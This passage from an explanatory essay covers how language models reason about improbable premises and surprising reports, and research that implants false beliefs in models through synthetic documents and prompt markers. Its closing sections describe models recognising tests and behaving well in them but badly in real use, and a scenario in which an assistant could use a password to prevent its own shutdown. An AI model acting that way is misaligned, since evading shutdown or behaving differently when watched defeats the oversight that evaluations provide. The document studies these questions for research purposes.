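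Training on counterfactual examples can replace one failure with another. When Yamin and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 160 such examples, it improved only slightly on premises that contradicted its knowledge. They also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts and then on counterfactual questions about it. These models first learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, and never learned to ignore an irrelevant premise reliably, although a third of the training questions contained one. A model makes the same error when an irrelevant premise leads it to place the Eiffel Tower in Canada.

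The small models did much better when their training included counterfactual questions from the start, scoring almost 100 per cent on every type of question. They learned faster when those questions were marked with a special symbol. But this result comes from a tiny artificial world. Yamin and colleagues also warn that such training can harm performance on ordinary factual questions.

### Writing the premise as a program

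Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, had models express the premise in computer code. They used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules are blocks of words on the board, and players change the rules by pushing the blocks. "Wall is Stop" makes walls solid, as one would expect, while "Wall is You" means that the player controls the wall.

| Player | Levels solved when the rules fit common sense | Levels solved when the rules contradict it |
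|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves directly | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves directly | 58% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to solve the level | 69% | 31% |
| Small model trained to write the rules as a program | 93% | 76% |
| People who had watched a tutorial | 96% | 82% |

The small model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, translated the rules on the board into a program, which a standard search algorithm used to choose the moves. Its roughly 600 training examples came in pairs with the same board but contradictory rules, so it could not learn to predict what a wall does from the word "wall". When the model was trained without this pairing, the system solved only 60 per cent of the levels that defied common sense.

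The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on levels of the same kind and planned with a search algorithm. The unusual levels may also be harder, since people did worse on them too. But people's scores fell by only 13 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 49 when it chose moves directly, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the models' decline.

Code works well here because the rules on the board determine everything that can happen, so a short program can represent the entire premise and its consequences. Nobody can write such a program for a world without smartphones. Where scientists have a good simulation, such as for the spread of volcanic ash, a language model could run it with the unusual premise as an input instead of relying on what it learned from ordinary cases.

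### Changing only the probability of the premise

These experiments mostly compare true premises with false or invented ones. They do not show whether a model reasons worse from a premise with a one-in-a-million chance of being true than from one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The bound d/P(E) allows larger errors for the less likely premise, but a model that accurately represents the mechanisms involved might do equally well with both.

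Kochelka and colleagues came closest to an answer when they grouped their results according to how each model had labelled the data. The largest models were almost equally faithful to data they had labelled factual (4.94) and data they had labelled counterfactual (4.92). Medium-sized models were slightly more faithful to data they had labelled counterfactual. Small models scored 3.88 on data they had labelled factual and 3.44 on data they had labelled counterfactual, but part of this difference arises because some small models used the "factual" label far more than others. Three labels are also a very coarse measure of probability, and the models only had to restate the data.

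A better experiment would change the probability of a premise while keeping its content almost the same, for example by changing the period in which an event happens. At a rate of one in 730,000 per year, a massive eruption at Yellowstone is extremely improbable next year but has a probability of about 75 per cent over the next million years. An experimenter could ask a model where the ash would fall in each case, specifying the same eruption size and season. The two answers should be nearly identical, so if the forecast for next year were much worse, the improbability of the premise would be a likely cause.

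The same pair of premises would test whether the model revises its other beliefs by the right amount. Under an indicative supposition, an eruption next year makes it likely that today's surveys have missed a large body of melt. An eruption in the next million years is very weak evidence that they have, because the chamber would have plenty of time to fill. A model that gave the same probability of missed melt in both cases would overlook this difference, even if it kept to the premise and explained every step.

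## What language models do when told that something very unlikely is true

A model asked to suppose an eruption at Yellowstone can take the eruption as given. If a user instead tells it that the volcano erupted this morning, the model has only that report as evidence, and must weigh how rarely such eruptions happen against how often people report them falsely.

### How much a surprising report should change a belief

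Bayes' rule applies to a report R of an event E as it did to discarded explanations. The odds of E after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely R is if E is true than if E is false.

Suppose an event E has a probability of one in ten thousand. A source always reports E if it happens, but also reports it one time in a hundred when it hasn't. The report is a hundred times as likely if E happened, so it raises the odds of E from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999. The probability of E is now about 1 per cent, so someone who still thinks the report is almost certainly false has reasoned correctly.

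More reports from equally reliable sources should change this quickly, provided that the sources are independent.

| Number of reports | Probability of E if the sources are independent | Probability of E if the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1% |

The false-report rate must measure how often this particular claim would be reported if it were false. Suppose a newspaper prints a winning lottery combination that had one chance in 14 million, and the paper misprints one result in a hundred. Readers can still be about 99 per cent sure of the result, because a misprint would be very unlikely to produce that particular combination. A shocking story about a president is different because people have reasons to invent that particular story.

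Being told that something happened is in one way easier to handle than supposing that it did. The report in the example has a probability of about 1 per cent, a hundred times that of the event, so the error bound d/P(R) is a hundred times smaller than d/P(E). But the answer still depends on rates that are hard to know. If the source made false reports only one time in a thousand, the probability of E given the report would be 9 per cent instead of 1. Doubting the report is therefore not an error in itself, as long as good enough evidence would remove the doubt.

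### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation or a hypothetical scenario.

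Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok its own questions, and most answered accurately.

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had training data ending in September 2024, so it had no record of the capture. This does not explain why it denied the capture. Data from 2024 could not include an event in 2026, so the missing record was no evidence either way. ChatGPT answered as if it had searched the web and found no reports, which would have been strong evidence against the capture because news organisations everywhere would have covered it.

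When the Tow Center repeated WIRED's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches. Marcus found the problem apparently fixed within a couple of hours and suspects that OpenAI had patched it. He thinks the episode reflects a deeper problem, which is that language models lack a stable world model they can revise.

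Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation to answer it. If the surprising premise triggered the flag, the system reduced computation on a question that especially needed checking.

A model's predictions should also allow for the time since its training data ended. A leader with a one in a thousand chance of losing power in any given week has about a 6 per cent chance of losing it within 15 months. But models may lack a reliable estimate of how much time has passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this with questions such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Models fine-tuned on example answers declined to answer 54 per cent of these prompts. Only 25 per cent of the responses gave the answer that was correct when the training data ended.

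### Genuine news that models judge false

A model may also trust one kind of source too little. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine articles from one collection and asked whether they were real or fake. The models saw only the text and could not search. DeepSeek-V3.2 called genuine entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than genuine hard news, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

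Part of this gap could be rational. If writers invent celebrity stories more often than political ones, a careful reader should also doubt genuine celebrity stories more. But when Lai told DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, its false alarms fell by about half and it caught about as many fakes as before, so many of those false alarms were avoidable. The same instruction had little effect on GPT-5.2. The study compares types of news, so it doesn't show how either model treats events that are themselves improbable.

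To apply Bayes' rule, a model must also distinguish a report from the event it describes, because a claim can be doubtful even when it is certain that someone made it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, accuracy was 28 points lower for prompts with "believe" and 50 points lower for prompts with "vaguely remember". The models often judged whether X was true instead of answering the question.

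Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. The models could evidently make the distinction, but often failed to do so unprompted.

Models can also rely too much on reports. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that forecasting models given recent news tended to give it more weight than long-run trends. One changed its forecast to yes after reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150 per cent. A model that accepted more of what it read would therefore not necessarily be more accurate.

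### Evidence against an earlier answer

A model's first verdict may affect how it interprets later evidence. For this reason, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, use one model to examine a video's content, another to search the web, and a third, much smaller model to combine their findings.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) measured this effect in nine models. Each of its 900 conversations states some general rules about things with invented names, then adds facts one at a time. For example, a conversation might state that Kitylus normally glow and that Deraw is a Kitylu, then add that Deraw is an exception. After each new fact, the model classifies a conclusion as holding, not holding or unknown. A program computes the correct answer from the rules, and the invented names prevent the model from relying on memorized facts.

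For cases where the model had just answered yes, the main measure is the difference between its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer and its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table gives this difference in percentage points for problems that use rules with exceptions and for problems that use properties that pass from a category to its members.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
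|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

In problems about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 per cent of the new facts that defeated a conclusion. The models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognised 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening it, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20 per cent of the time. The stated rules required the answer to change, although in everyday reasoning evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

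Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias. A model that always repeated its last answer would show a gap of 100 points too, so the measure cannot distinguish a bias against unwelcome evidence from a general tendency to repeat answers. Extended reasoning almost removed the gap for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a large gap. Results also depended on the order of the questions. On rules with exceptions, Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts version went from no gap to a gap of 26 points when the researchers first asked about the effect of each fact.

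The invented claims are not improbable to begin with, so the study tests only whether models revise an answer. A model that had first denied Maduro's capture would have needed to do this when a user showed it the news.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe 24 false claims, and then tested how deep the belief went. The claims fall into four classes of plausibility:

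| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The researchers compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first, prompting, used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) that Claude wrote for each claim. The second, editing, used a program called AlphaEdit to directly change the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 invented texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim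 as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

For each claim, the researchers first wrote a description of a world in which it was true because, as with imaging, the claim alone does not determine which world to consider. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for example, a year on Earth might be a different length, or something might keep it the same.

The first group of tests checked whether the model used the claim. For the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Editing did badly on these tests. Prompting and document training did well, except that egregious claims had less influence on practical tasks.

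The second group of tests challenged the claim. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often gave up beliefs that came from a prompt but mostly kept those that came from training on documents, apart from some of the egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

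The third group examined the model's internal activity. Classifiers trained to separate true from false statements usually labeled the claims implanted by prompting or document training as true. A stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, used classifiers trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The classifiers may have detected quirks of the invented documents, such as frequent words for surprise, rather than disbelief in the model.

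### Why the inverse-cube law stayed brittle

The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. When asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

Part of this change could be rational, even though the two answers seem to reflect incompatible beliefs. A request to find the error in a text implies that it contains one. Suppose a text makes ten independent claims, and a reader gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.9. If exactly one is false, the probability that it is the tenth is about 0.55. The reader can therefore accept the tenth claim in ordinary use and still name it as the likely error. On this reading, the model assigned the inverse-cube law a lower probability than the rest of the text.

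It had good reason to, because the training had left most of its other knowledge of physics in place. For example, planets could not have stable orbits under an inverse-cube law, and the model had learned from a vast number of texts that they do. A false claim about one golfer's decision is easier to fit in because it conflicts with far less of what the model has learned.

The model's original probabilities partly predicted which beliefs it would adopt. Before the training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation in the training's success on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

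### Training on documents labelled false

Under Bayes' rule, a source that would say the same thing whether or not it was true provides no evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were false. Replacing the invented experts and institutions in the documents with real, respected ones made no difference.

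The 40,000 documents were also far from independent, since a single process produced them all from one description. A reader who knew this would treat them as one report. But the training rewarded the model for predicting the text, which does not require accounting for who wrote it or why.

Training on documents marked as false often led the model to believe the claims in them, but one variation prevented this. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt listed the false claims, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the prompt was removed, the model no longer endorsed the claims.

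### Beliefs that a prompt can switch on

Document training requires a separate run for each new claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe anything placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim between the markers before each document, and tested it on claims it had not seen.

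A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When a user argued against the claim, the belief was weaker than one from a separate training run. Egregious claims were again among the hardest to implant.

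In these tests, resistance to argument counts as a sign of deep belief, but it is not always a sign of good reasoning. In one test, the user tells the model that authoritative references contradict the false claim, and the model passes if it still asserts the claim. A model that followed Bayes' rule would often drop the claim, depending on how much it trusted the user.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". For the original model, these terms were much more frequent when the prompt had a false claim between the markers than when it had no claim. The trained model treated such a claim much like a true one. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on some tests. They warn that this may have taught it to hide the source of a claim without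 making it believe the claim more deeply.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar doubt about document training in general. The model may be playing a role, or its belief may depend on the context, and checking whether either is true is as hard as it is for any other belief a model appears to have.

### When an unlikely situation looks like a test

Researchers implant beliefs partly to learn how a model would behave in situations too rare or dangerous to wait for. They usually stage such a situation, and the model may recognise it as staged. Sutradhar and Roger note that a model that can recognise tests might behave well in them and badly in real use. They cite, among other evidence, a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*.

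It can be rational for a model to suspect that it is being tested. Suppose an AI office assistant finds, in one inbox, a plan to shut it down and a password that would let it prevent the shutdown. Suppose also, with invented figures, that one conversation in a thousand is a test, one test in a hundred uses this scenario, and the scenario really happens in one conversation in ten million. The scenario is then a hundred times as likely to be a test as to be real. The same calculation can lead a model to treat a strange prompt as fiction or a simulation.

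The test could still predict what the model would do if the same thing really happened, because a real case that looked identical would make the model just as suspicious. The prediction fails if the real case has details that the staged one lacks, such as years of genuine correspondence, or if the opportunity to do harm comes in a more ordinary form that doesn't make the model suspicious. A model could also mistake a real emergency for a test and act as though nothing were at stake.

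One remedy is to stage more ordinary situations. If the scenario occurred in one real conversation in 100,000, the model should assign about equal probability to a test and a real case. Evaluators could also offer the same harmful choice in several scenarios, some more plausible than others. If the model behaved worse in the more plausible scenarios, its good behavior in the least plausible one would be poor evidence of how it behaves in everyday use.

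Another remedy is to use document training to implant the belief that the situation is real. Slocum and colleagues found that models that had learned about this kind of training beforehand were no less susceptible to it, which gives some reason for optimism. But the model would have to keep the belief throughout a scenario full of evidence against it, and implanted beliefs were weakest when they conflicted with what the model already knew.

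Sutradhar and Roger tested their special markers in scenarios where an AI agent could act against its users' interests. The markers did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt or rewriting the scenario. The small model they used often acted as if it believed ordinary prompts anyway. They expect that belief could be harder to implant in more capable models, which are better at detecting claims that conflict with their existing knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed what it was told about its own situation, because they could not distinguish belief from playing along based on its behaviour alone.
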